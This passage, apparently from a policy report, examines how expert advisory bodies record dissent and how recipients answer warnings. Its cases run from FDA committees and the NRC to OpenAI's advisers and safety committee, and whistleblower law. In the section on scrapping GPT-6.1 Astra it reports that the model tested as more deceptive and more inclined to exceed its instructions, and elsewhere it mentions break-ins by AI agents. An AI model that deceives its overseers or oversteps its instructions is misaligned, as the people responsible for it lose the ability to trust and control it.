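Dissenters can also be right that a danger is smaller than the majority believes. A 2002 Academies report on fuel economy estimated that making cars smaller and lighter had caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, dissented because they thought the evidence could not support such an estimate. Lighter cars protect their own occupants less but do less damage to others, and in 2017 the economists Antonio Bento, Kevin Gillingham and Kevin Roth found that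 fuel economy standards had, on balance, reduced deaths.

These cases are easy to find because later evidence made them interesting. Many other dissents were probably mistaken and forgotten, so although these examples show that a signed dissent can be valuable, they can't be used to estimate how often such dissents are right.

### Differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

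The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power in the United States, has a procedure for its own employees and contractors instead of committee members. It is more detailed than the others about who must answer. An employee who disagrees with an established position of the agency can file a "differing professional opinion". Under a directive from the NRC (2023), the steps were as follows:

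1. The employee normally raises the disagreement informally, then submits a form that describes the agency's position, the objection, and the likely consequences if the agency does not change course.
2. A programme manager screens the form within ten business days and may try to settle the matter through discussion.
3. The agency sets up a panel, normally of three people, one of them from a list that the employee may supply. The employee's boss, and that boss's own boss, cannot chair it.
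4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee and investigates. It should disregard the employee's motives and qualifications.
5. A senior manager reads the panel's report, which is not binding, and sends the employee a decision with reasons.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.

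The targets were 135 business days for a decision, 15 to file an appeal, and 77 for the appeal itself. The total is about 45 weeks, which is slow for a warning about an AI system that a company might replace within months. A separate procedure covers documents still in draft.

The public sees less of a dissent at the NRC than of one at EFSA. Employees can ask the NRC to publish the file with their names removed, but managers decide whether to release it. The NRC does not accept anonymous filings under this procedure. An employee can file through a manager who keeps their name secret, although a freedom of information request might reveal it. The directive prohibits retaliation. The NRC revised it partly in response to its own 2018 study of reprisals, so a ban on retaliation had evidently not ended concern about reprisals.

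Some filings may never be proved right or wrong. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that it should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his objection and, in 2014, his appeal. No such earthquake has happened since, but even a plant that couldn't withstand one could run for decades without experiencing one.

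Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency revised its procedures on 6 March 2026 to resolve cases faster. An official told Nuclear News that the NRC had been slow to resolve cases and that many were "not all that safety significant". Congress had asked that each objection affect decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. That is sensible for minor complaints, but people often disagree about how significant a danger is, so a manager who screens out objections as insignificant may be deciding the dispute before anyone has examined it.

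*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* found 155 disagreements among staff in the agency's reviews of new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. Of these, 137 were between people from different disciplines or involved the agency's leaders, and only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. This suggests that a body of specialists in the same field will have less dissent to record.

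Twelve of the disagreements were about whether to approve the drug at all. In 11 of them, the FDA approved it with a requirement for further study or a plan to manage its risks. The dissent may have led to these conditions, or obvious problems with the drugs may have led to both the dissent and the conditions.

### The EU's expert group and its red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. Roughly half came from companies or business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch. The rest were mostly academics, with a few people from consumer and civil rights groups. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. The group's main tasks were to write voluntary ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments.

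Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the group, described the drafting of the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. His job, shared with Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, was to propose "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They discussed lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control.

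According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä gently asked whether the group could delete the word "non-negotiable". Many industry members, and others who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the term "red lines". Metzinger wrote that three of the lines disappeared and that the group weakened the rest and called them "critical concerns". He described the guidelines as lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also as the best in the world on the subject. He accused industry of using ethics debates to delay regulation.

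The group's published texts support part of this account but also provide a defence against it. In the December 2018 draft, the group acknowledged that its members had not agreed on how worrying the "critical concerns" were, and asked the public for comments. The final version, in April 2019, kept a section on these concerns, which covered the tracking of individuals, AI that poses as human, citizen scoring, autonomous weapons and longer-term dangers. It also included a note that the members supported the overall framework but did not necessarily agree with every statement.

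Members who opposed red lines could also argue that prohibitions did not belong in voluntary guidelines, which companies can ignore. The group's June 2019 policy recommendations did call for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The EU's AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring, so the softer wording in April did not prevent a firm rule on at least that concern.

The warning about uncontrollable AI fared worse. The final guidelines suggested regular assessments of long-term concerns because their impact could be high. A footnote said that some people counted artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) and superintelligence among these concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic. The words "some" and "many" did not show how the 52 members had divided, whether the developers were mostly on one side, or what evidence either side had.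 Seven years later, control over AI models was one of the three subjects on which the White House wanted PCAST's advice.

Neither account establishes what caused the change. Metzinger was a disappointed participant, and the guidelines record no vote that would show whether the developers overrode a majority or belonged to one. Bergmann worked for a company that used AI, so the disagreement was not simply between industry and everyone else. Under EFSA's procedure, Metzinger could have attached his objection to the guidelines, and the group would have had to discuss it. He published it in a newspaper instead, so officials who later read the guidelines would not have found it in them.

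### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* records disagreement mainly by presenting a range of views. Bengio and a team of independent experts control the text. A panel representing about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advises them, and AI companies can comment on drafts, but neither governments nor developers can block a sentence.

The 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. This summary is much better than "unlikely" because it preserves the argument for acting on a small probability. But it omits how many experts held each view and who they were. An official might reasonably respond differently if nine in ten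 experts considered the danger implausible than if one in three did.

The interim edition of May 2024 went further and included a section on differing views. It contains the clearest named dissent in the series, from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the panel, who objected that the wording was too alarming. He said it could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. Optimists and pessimists can both record minority opinions, so both have a reason to support the practice.

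Governments can also show disagreement by withholding their support. Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, but readers can't tell from this which findings, if any, the US government disputed.

### Disagreement on the UN panel

When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The vote recorded disagreement about whether to have this panel, not about anything it had found.

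The 2025 resolution that governs the panel calls for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. It sets out no procedure for members who disagree with a report's text. A member who thinks the evidence justifies banning some kind of AI cannot expect the report to recommend a ban and has no guaranteed place to argue for one.

The IPCC has clearer rules. Its authors are supposed to describe differing scientific views, especially those that matter to policy. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and try to reach consensus. If they fail, the IPCC explains the differing views and records them on request. That rule protects governments more than individual scientists, and line-by-line approval gives every government a chance to soften a sentence. The UN's AI panel avoids that pressure, but it could still record its own members' differing views on request.

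### Authority, clarity and cranks

A single agreed text has advantages. It helps officials who must make a decision but may be unable to settle a dispute between experts. If people from rival companies, universities and governments all accept a statement, critics cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of one faction. Members who must agree also have a reason to answer each other's objections, which may make the text better than anyone's first draft.

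Published dissent can also be misused. Tobacco companies spent decades publicising the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer. An AI company that opposes a safety rule could quote one dissenter and ignore the other 39 members of a panel. Printing every objection at equal length also makes a crank's view look as credible as the majority's.

Being outnumbered on a panel does not make an expert's view unreasonable. In *Qualichem In Vivo*, scientists used the same criteria to rate the quality of studies on bisphenol A, and their ratings still differed substantially. The paper argues that consensus procedures can favour strong personalities and lose important minority opinions. It also argues that a minority on a committee may not be a minority in science, because its size depends on how the members were chosen. *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* notes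 that six countries supply more than two-thirds of the experts on EFSA's panels. On an AI advisory body made up largely of developers, a view that is common among outside researchers could look eccentric.

Requiring consensus can even remove a warning that most members support. Suppose each of 13 members independently has a 90% chance of accepting a paragraph about a rare but catastrophic accident. If all 13 must agree, the paragraph has about a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of being included. If 11 votes are enough, the chance is about 87%. If any one member can attach it as a minority opinion, it will almost certainly appear, as long as someone is willing to sign it. In practice, members bargain, so a paragraph that somebody dislikes usually survives in a weaker form. For a rare catastrophe, the weaker form tends to omit the size of the harm and a number for its probability, which are what the recipient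 most needs.

This loss adds to any tendency among scientists to understate dangers they cannot yet model, and it affects warnings about unlikely dangers more than others. If most members consider a danger likely, they will insist on keeping the warning in the text. Members can easily give up a warning about a danger with a 3% chance in exchange for a stronger sentence elsewhere, although by the earlier arithmetic that chance may be sufficient reason to delay a release.

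A body can keep most of the authority of consensus and still print a dissenting warning. It can agree on a main text, let any member add a signed page that identifies the disputed sentence and gives a probability and reasons, and print the majority's reply beside it. The reply is the best protection against cranks, because it lets readers see why a weak objection fails. If the majority cannot write a good reply, the recipient should know that before making a decision.

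## What the recipient does with a warning

The recipient of a clear warning may follow it, reject it or wait for more evidence. The FDA's decisions are the best guide to how often each happens, because researchers can compare them with the votes of its advisory committees.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, members voted on whether to approve a new drug. The researchers checked what the FDA had done by one year after each vote and by November 2022.

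| Committee's majority | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The later figures leave out eight votes because the committee voted again on the same drug.

By November 2022 the FDA had gone against its committees' advice on 25 new drugs. It approved 20 that a committee had opposed and withheld only five that a committee had supported. A yes vote therefore predicted the final outcome much better than a no vote did.

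Many of the approvals against advice came years later. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. New trial results may have appeared in the meantime, in which case the agency was not really overruling its advisers. But it asked the committee to vote again on only eight drugs. The committee changed from no to yes on six of them, and the FDA approved all eight. The FDA most clearly overruled warnings about two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, which it approved before it had the clinical trial results that advisers had voted to wait for.

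Over a shorter period, the FDA looks more cautious than its advisers. One year after the vote, it had approved eight drugs against advice, but 22 drugs with a committee's support were still unapproved. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found a similar pattern at 88 meetings. They counted the votes of permanent members separately from those of temporary members, whom the FDA invites to particular meetings. Within a year, the agency went against the temporary members' recommendation 11 times, and in nine of those cases the members had favoured putting the drug on the market or keeping it there. It went against the permanent members 17 times, and they had favoured the drug in 10 of those cases. So the FDA often delays drugs that its advisers support, and sometimes later approves drugs that they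 did not support.

Overall, the FDA's decisions on new drugs matched 88% of the votes. That number overstates the committees' influence, because most votes and most decisions are favourable. If the agency had approved the same number of drugs without regard to the votes, votes and decisions would still have matched about 62% of the time. The remaining agreement could mean that the advisers persuaded the agency, that both read the same data in the same way, or that the FDA chose members and questions to suit a decision it already favoured. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of what influences the agency besides trial evidence. Close agreement with committees was the most consistent finding, but agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

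Members who dissent sometimes get the result they wanted. The eight members who opposed volanesorsen lost the vote, but the FDA never approved the drug. The agency also asked for the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab after a committee had voted to keep them.

The FDA may also weigh things that its advisers do not. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, despite a negative vote from its advisers. According to Forrest and colleagues, the head of the FDA's drug centre overruled the agency's scientific reviewers after citing a concern that rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances. A recipient is entitled to consider such things, but a committee that has voted only on the medical evidence cannot tell from the decision alone whether the recipient rejected its judgement of that evidence.

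### Aducanumab

The best-known warning that the FDA has overruled in recent years concerns aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested that both would fail. After analysing more data, it concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial. The other trial showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members answered no, one was uncertain and none answered yes. Senior FDA staff and Biogen had both presented a favourable case to the members, although one of the agency's statisticians disagreed.

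On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on whether clearing amyloid was a good enough reason to approve the drug.

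Three committee members resigned within days of the approval: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard. Knopman had recused himself from the vote because he had worked on one of the trials. Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He also co-authored the count of 409 meetings above, so he is hardly neutral about the FDA, but anyone can check the count against public records.

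The resignations drew attention to the decision but did not reverse it. In July 2021 the FDA narrowed the drug's label to patients with mild disease, like those in the trials. In April 2022 Medicare, which insures older Americans, limited coverage of the drug mostly to patients in clinical trials, in effect siding with the committee. A congressional inquiry later found that the approval had followed an "atypical" process and that the FDA had collaborated inappropriately with the manufacturer, according to Forrest and colleagues. Few people ever took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The company said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

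That trial will therefore not show whether the ten members were right about the drug. Two newer drugs that also clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed decline modestly in large trials, and committees backed both unanimously. This somewhat supports the FDA's view that clearing amyloid can help patients, but it does not make up for the weaknesses in the evidence for aducanumab, which the committee had voted on.

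The FDA published its reasoning on the day of the approval and released internal reviews later, but its explanation relied on an argument that the advisers had never had a chance to test. Publishing reasons is much more useful if the advisers can still reply to them.

### A duty to respond

A duty to respond requires the recipient to answer advice in public and give reasons for rejecting it. One of the strictest in the United States covers safety at nuclear weapons plants. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the energy secretary, whose department runs the plants. The board, which has up to five members and a technical staff, cannot order a plant to change anything, but the law makes its recommendations hard to ignore.

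The board first sends a draft to the secretary, who has 30 days to comment. It then publishes the final recommendation in the *Federal Register*. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to Congress. The department must give the board a plan for whatever the secretary accepts within 90 days and should normally finish the work within a year. If the board believes a danger is severe or imminent, it also sends its recommendation to the president. The deadlines can be extended, and classified details stay secret.

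This procedure gives the board the chance that the aducanumab committee lacked, which is to answer the recipient's reasons before the decision is final.

The board has made roughly 60 recommendations since 1990, and secretaries have accepted nearly all of them at least in part. Acceptance has not always led to prompt action. In 1994 the board urged the department to stabilise dangerous materials left over when weapons production stopped. The secretary agreed, but the work fell so far behind that the board issued another recommendation on it in 2000.

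The recipient can also reject a warning. In 2019 the board warned that an accident at the South Carolina plant that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons, could expose many workers to dangerous doses. The secretary rejected the recommendation, arguing that the department was already making improvements. The board reaffirmed it but did not get its way, though outsiders could see both sides' reasons.

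A recipient can also weaken a duty to respond by withholding information from its advisers. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and staff. Board members objected, and Congress strengthened the board's right of access the following year. An AI company that had to respond to its advisers could similarly limit what they see.

The high rate of acceptance does not prove that the duty works. The board may avoid recommendations that it expects a secretary to reject, and there is no similar board without the duty to compare it with. The rule clearly requires the secretary to respond, which takes little effort and leaves the secretary free to reject the recommendation.

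A weaker duty applies to committees that advise the president. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress either what the government proposes to do about the recommendations or why it will do nothing. If that rule covers PCAST's pending report on AI risk, the response might not come until 2028. By then companies will probably have replaced the models the report discusses.

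### OpenAI's council and the erotic mode

Companies do not owe such an answer to the councils they appoint. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI consists mainly of psychologists and other researchers who study how technology affects mental health, and several of them specialize in children and teenagers. OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025 and promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on how its products should behave in sensitive situations. Hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults.

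The Decoder's article *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarised a Wall Street Journal report on what followed. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

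Data supported the worry about minors. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify up to 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. Some OpenAI employees had also raised concerns, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content.

There was also a case for the product. Altman wrote that "we are not the elected moral police of the world", and many people would agree that adults may read and write what they like. The council's specialists in mental health and child development are well placed to judge the harm, but they have no special authority on how much freedom adults should have. Their unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI chose them for similar expertise.

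In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode without setting a new date. It said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. It also said the mode was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) noted that this was OpenAI's third major product reversal in a week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI now wanted to wait for long-term research. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported from Brazil that in September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still refused requests for adult content.

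The council got the outcome it wanted, at least for now, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. OpenAI heard the warning in January and kept to its plan. By late March, investors had objected, staff had resisted and the age system was still making mistakes. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that the investors' and staff's opposition was decisive. The council may have influenced them, particularly since newspapers revealed its opposition between the March postponement and the indefinite halt. That influence would have come through a leak rather than the procedure OpenAI had set up.

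OpenAI's public commitments would not have revealed the warning. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI promises to remain accountable for its choices, but it does not promise to publish the council's advice or respond to it. If nobody had talked to a reporter, the public would have known that a product was late but not that there had been a warning.

### A committee that can stop a release

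OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has more power than the council, but at first it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors who led it when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024 the company made it an independent oversight committee of the board (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

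OpenAI (2025) describes the committee as having "the authority to delay a release". Kolter told the Associated Press, more mildly, that members could "request delays" until the company had taken certain precautions. The difference matters when a launch date is close, because the company could decline a request. Only a dispute would show which description is accurate.

The committee gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. A non-profit foundation now controls the company that makes ChatGPT, and the committee belongs to the foundation's board. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements to the change. Under those agreements, safety decisions must come before financial ones. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's,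 though he may attend the company board's meetings as an observer.

That makes the committee independent of management, but not of the company's financial performance. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in the company, so a delay that lowers OpenAI's value also leaves the foundation less money for its charitable work. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticised the reorganisation, points out that directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions. But it says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, which suggests some doubt about how the rule works in practice.

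On 9 September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded a research organisation on the subject. Like Kolter, he can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

Unusually, Christiano published a warning about AI on the day he joined the OpenAI board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it. Because his warning is public, OpenAI would find it hard to claim later that nobody on the committee had raised the danger.

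Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI. He will take no part in its work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but it means a very small agency can't use one of its most experienced people for the work it exists to do.

Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In 2026 OpenAI held back two models for safety reasons, but nothing public links the committee to either delay.

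The first was Astra. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused the model's development over its ability to carry out cyberattacks and had informed the White House. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, in an assessment set out in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model to reach that level, which under OpenAI's own rules meant stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI released it on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch covers seven points on safeguards and test results and does not mention the committee.

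Later in September the company dropped the planned October release of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reported the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Jain is an employee, and it is unclear whether the committee insisted on the decision, approved it or only heard about it.

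The committee may have influence even without a known veto, because managers who expect it to block a model may hold the model back themselves. Outsiders could not tell such a committee from one that always gave way. Christiano asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the committee cannot meet that standard while its work is secret. It could do so without revealing anything sensitive by publishing each year how many releases it had reviewed, delayed and made conditional on further safeguards.

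Jackson credits OpenAI for scrapping the release but makes the more basic argument that no private company should make such decisions alone, since each has strong financial reasons to release and a competitor may not show the same restraint. Voluntary restraint can also end quickly. Axios noted that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it could not control them, then rolled this back in February 2026.

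### The Axon resignations

An overruled adviser can still resign and say why. In 2018 Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed.

In 2022 the board considered a small trial of Taser-armed drones for police, and voted 8 to 4 against it. That May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for use against such attackers. His plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected, since it involved schools and constant surveillance. The board objected publicly the same day.

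On 5 June Smith paused the project and said in a statement that he regretted that some members had chosen to withdraw. The next day nine of the 12 members published their resignation, writing that they had lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner.

The resignations therefore became public just after the pause, but Smith knew about them when he announced it. They probably contributed to the pause, as did the board's statement on 2 June and widespread criticism from civil liberties groups and the press. That criticism might have stopped the project without any resignations. The members can clearly take credit for making the disagreement public within hours, which they could do because they had already voted on a specific product and the public could see that Axon was ignoring the result.

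The departures also meant that Axon lost its most critical advisers, while the company remained free to change its position. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the board had argued against in 2019. Barry Friedman, a law professor and one of the nine who left, criticised the test, but he was no longer an adviser to Axon.

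Suppose an adviser who stays has a 5% chance of changing each of the next ten decisions, including the one in dispute. Resigning would give a 30% chance of changing the disputed decision and no influence over the other nine. If all ten matter equally, staying changes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 decisions on average and resigning changes 0.3, so the adviser should stay. Resigning becomes the better choice if the disputed decision matters more than 1.8 times as much as each of the others. An adviser whom the company never listens to loses no influence by resigning.

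### Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 to call attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development. According to *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a news story republished by Ammon News, the resignation "seems to have worked".

The evidence supports crediting him with little more than drawing attention. OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment the following day, but OpenAI is a different company, and boards do not usually find and approve a new director overnight. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development that same month, but there were many other pressures toward a slowdown, including a series of break-ins by AI agents, so nobody can isolate the effect of one resignation.

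Coxon was an employee, not an adviser. No advisory body had considered his warning, so his departure is not an example of a recipient overruling such a body. The Axon members had voted and made a narrow demand, which a company could meet by pausing one product. Coxon objected to the way companies were developing AI, which no single announcement could resolve.

On the other hand, employees usually know more than outside advisers and give up more when they leave. A researcher who leaves a leading AI company gives up a large salary and perhaps shares, while a member of an unpaid or lightly paid ethics board loses little more than a CV entry. By the earlier reasoning about warnings that involve personal sacrifice, this is some evidence that the researcher is sincere, though not that the researcher is right. Leaving can also bring legal risks. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to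 sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing employees for disclosing a danger and from using contracts to prevent such disclosures. The protection has three important limits.

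It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and discovers a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The warning from OpenAI's well-being council would not have qualified, because it concerned separate harms to lonely users rather than a single incident on that scale.

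The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not mention journalists. Someone who resigns and publishes an essay is relying on the ordinary freedom to quit and speak, and any confidentiality agreement still applies to company secrets.

SB 53 contains a modest duty to respond. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers, send each person who reports one a monthly update on the investigation, and inform the company's officers and directors every quarter. An employee who reports a concern may therefore be entitled to more of a response than a council of professors that has unanimously opposed a product.

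Outside advisers get none of these protections because they are not employees. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have extended its whistleblower protections to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Directors on a board committee are not normally employees either, but they have the power to demand information and a legal duty to use it.

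European law offers broader protection. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed contractors, volunteers and non-executive directors, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. An outside adviser to an AI company would probably qualify. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. But it covers breaches of law, so it may not protect someone who warns about a product that is dangerous but legal.

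The gap matters less for advisers than it would for staff, because a professor does not depend on an AI company for a salary. But the company can still end an adviser's appointment, withdraw access to its models or sue over a broken confidentiality agreement. It could remove most of that risk itself by giving each adviser a contractual right to publish a disagreement, without company secrets, after the company has had a fixed time to reply.
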